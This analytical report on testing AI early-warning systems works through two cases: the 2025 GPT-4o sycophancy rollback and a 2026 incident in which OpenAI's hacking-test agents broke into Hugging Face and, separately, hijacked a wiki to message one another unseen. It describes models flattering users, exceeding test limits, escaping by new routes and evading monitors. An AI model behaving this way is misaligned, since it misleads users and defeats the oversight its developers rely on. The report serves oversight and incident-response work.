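The team first lists dated events of the kind the system should catch, such as faulty updates or break-ins by AI agents. It then adds quiet periods, when people used AI about as much but nothing went wrong. Without quiet periods, a rule that raised an alarm every day would get a perfect score. Some quiet periods should include scares, such as a launch that worried people but turned out fine.

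For each date, the team reconstructs each signal using only the data that a decision-maker could have seen then. A report that reached a database in June is not evidence of what anyone knew in April, even if the entry is dated April. The table shows an invented test of one alarm on six events and two quiet years.

| | Data as they stood at the time | Final, corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Events that raised an alarm in time | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
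| False alarms | 8 | 3 |
| Precision | 33% | 67% |

The corrected data make the alarm look twice as precise as it was.

The team should also record when each alarm went off, when somebody decided what to do and when the decision took effect. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that would supply many of these dates for a security breach. The questions cover how long the developer took to detect the breach and then to contain it, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how quickly the developer told those affected. An alarm that goes off after the warning window closes counts as a miss.

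Hindsight is the main danger, because early signs look obvious to anyone who knows the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

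To guard against this, the team should write down the alarm rule before opening the records. If it adjusts the rule to fit some events, it should test the rule on others. It can also give case files that stop at a certain date to people who don't know which cases ended badly, although this is hard with famous cases.

Records show what people decided under the rules and staffing of the day, but not how a new duty officer would act or how anyone would handle a harm that has never happened. A tabletop exercise can help test both. The organiser gives the people who would respond a scenario in instalments and times each decision. The instalments might be an alert at two in the morning, a puzzling log an hour later and then a call from a journalist. The exercise may reveal an out-of-date phone number, or two managers who each believe that only the other can stop a test.

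Some scenarios should turn out to be harmless, so that participants don't learn to switch off every system. Even then, decision times in an exercise are probably shorter than in real life, because participants expect trouble and lose nothing by switching off an imaginary system.

### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), is a good first case. On 2 May, OpenAI published an account of what its checks had shown.

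| Check | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Before release | Generally good, including on behaviour, but none used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Before release | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Before release | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not explicitly flagged |
| Live use and user feedback | 25 to 27 April | By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended |

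The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on the same kind of evidence. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also uses those ratings to judge trials. A model that had learned to please users would do well in the trial. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

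The expert testers therefore gave the only warning before release, and OpenAI later described its decision to launch as "the wrong call".

A developer could hold back any update its testers dislike, but a fair test of that rule also needs the testers' opinions of updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. If testers had felt uneasy about five updates and only one had gone wrong, their precision would be 20 per cent. A delay would then be justified only if the loss it caused were less than a fifth of the harm that a real alarm would let OpenAI prevent. OpenAI's account covers the testers' reaction to only one update, so outsiders cannot calculate their actual precision.

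After the release, users' posts and OpenAI's data both pointed to the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) links the rollback to complaints. But OpenAI does not separate the effect of public posts from that of other feedback, so it is unclear which signal came first.

Either was fast enough to prevent most of the harm. Five major updates in about 11 months is one every ten weeks or so, and the sycophantic model might have stayed in use for about ten weeks without a rollback. Instead, OpenAI replaced it about four days after completing the release. But the rollback came too late for anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement to do something impulsive.

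OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. The new tests should catch a similar update, but letting testers' judgement block a launch matters more for failures that nobody has yet thought to measure.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The last column shows the time from 11 July, when, according to OpenAI, the agents first compromised Hugging Face's live systems.

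| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Earliest unusual activity that OpenAI later found in its records | 82 before |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees unusual behaviour, including unauthorised internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | 14 before |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage in an internal system | 7 before |
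| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to take the system offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | 4 before |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents compromise Hugging Face's systems | 0 to 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 after |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were probably responsible | 9 after |
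| 21 July | OpenAI makes a public statement | 10 after |

Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, according to Fortune (2026), which would shorten each advance warning by two days.

KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned three days later that the attack was its own. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, because they were the ones its attacker had stolen.

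OpenAI (2026) said in its public statement on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not mention the signs from May and June. Those signs appeared in the technical report 36 days later. Anyone testing a warning system against the July statement would have wrongly concluded that there were almost no early signs to detect.

### The official response

GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. In California, an official from the governor's emergency services office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

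Arnold and Llerena explain why the law arguably did not apply. The breach injured nobody, so it could count only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. The law covers such a case only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They object that officials often can't judge that risk until they have a report. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the European Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies by 26 August, less than four weeks after gaining its enforcement powers under the AI Act. By mid-October, OpenAI and Anthropic were known to be among the companies questioned. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office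 had found them insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's public statement, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

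Legal uncertainty may explain some of the delay. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Faster action by the Commission could not have prevented this breach, because the breach was over before OpenAI knew about it. However, a formal finding might influence how developers run later tests.

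### Which signals could have warned in time

The table compares the two cases at each link of the warning chain: event, observation, record, alarm, decision and effect. It counts OpenAI's logs of its internal tests as usage telemetry, although the agents were not yet working for customers.

| Signal | GPT-4o: in time? | GPT-4o: failed link | Hugging Face: in time? | Hugging Face: failed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
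| Compute and investment | No | Observation: spending does not reveal flattery | No | Observation: spending does not reveal a break-in |
| Evaluation results | Yes: testers felt uneasy before release | Observation (no test for sycophancy), then decision | Partly: scores could show hacking skill, but not whether agents would stay within limits | Observation |
| Usage telemetry | Yes: live feedback, though not the earlier trial | Observation, in the trial | Yes: signs from May onwards | Alarm in May, decision in June and July |
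| Incident reports | No: OpenAI acted first | Record: no report before the rollback | No: Hugging Face's disclosure came after the breach | Record: earlier signs stayed inside OpenAI |
| Online chatter | Yes: complaints came within days | None | No known warning before 16 July | Observation: outsiders could not see the test |

### Did the decision fail, or the data?

The dates suggest that OpenAI had enough data to prevent the breach and made the wrong decision. The 27 June alert came 14 days before the breach. On 19 July, responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the first alert. If they had acted as quickly in June, they would have stopped that run almost two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

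The June decision may have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. The evaluation involved hacking, so suspicious network activity could easily have looked like part of the test. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Suppose only one in 50 was real, stopping a run cost $10,000 and a breach would cause $1 million of damage. Stopping would still be right, because the 2 per cent chance that an alert was real exceeds the 1 per cent needed to justify the cost. But staff who had just dismissed 49 alerts might well dismiss the next one.

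An internal team had seen the unusual behaviour in May, but OpenAI says its significance was still not clear in early July to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. This was a failure of the alarm, because the observation never reached those leaders in a form they understood. OpenAI's monitoring then missed the breach itself, and the next alert came six days after the breach ended.

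Stopping the evaluation in June might not have been enough either. In July, staff took the affected system offline and repaired the weaknesses they had found in the software, but they did not find out why the agents were attacking it. They restarted the hacking evaluations two days later, and the agents soon got out by another route. The decision to resume is stronger evidence of poor judgement than the decision on 27 June, because by then staff knew that the agents had gained high-level access to an internal system.

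OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising such behaviour can require several specialist teams. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company has checked it. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, the two research organisations OpenAI allowed to investigate, agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. Their inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it also excluded the signs from May.

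OpenAI has since changed both its monitoring and how it decides whether to stop an activity. It is extending programs that read a model's written reasoning and actions to all work in which models use tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a program finding worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. After a similar alert, staff would now be expected to pause the evaluation that continued in June because nobody decided to stop it.

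According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That would be enough time if the response were like the one on 19 July. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so catching the same incident is a weak test. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate. If it ran a million tests a day and the monitor wrongly paged staff about one in 10,000, they would receive 100 false alerts a day. Checking these at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours, and staff would soon be tempted to dismiss them quickly.

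### What two cases cannot show

Catching both events would be weak evidence of how often a warning system works. A system that catches only 22 per cent of events would still catch two out of two about one time in 20, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be that low. Ten catches out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74 per cent. Neither of the two cases includes a quiet period, so they cannot be used to estimate precision.

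Both cases come from one company, which supplied most of the evidence about itself. Both harms developed within days and had a clear end. The harm from a biased hiring tool may have no start date, and its warning signs may be spread across the records of hundreds of employers.

Tests on past events can include only the incidents that somebody noticed, which tends to make warning systems look better than they are. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes one that almost went unnoticed. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages, leaving about 18,000 posts. No monitoring system caught them, and outside researchers eventually found the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. It has also sent the Commission a report, but the Commission would not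 say when OpenAI sent it, so outsiders cannot work out how long the company took to report.

A developer could build a less biased set of test cases by checking a random sample of its old logs as well as its known incidents. If investigators read 1,000 randomly chosen test runs in full and found five serious failures, they could check how many of the five had triggered an alarm at the time and count the false alarms in the other 995.
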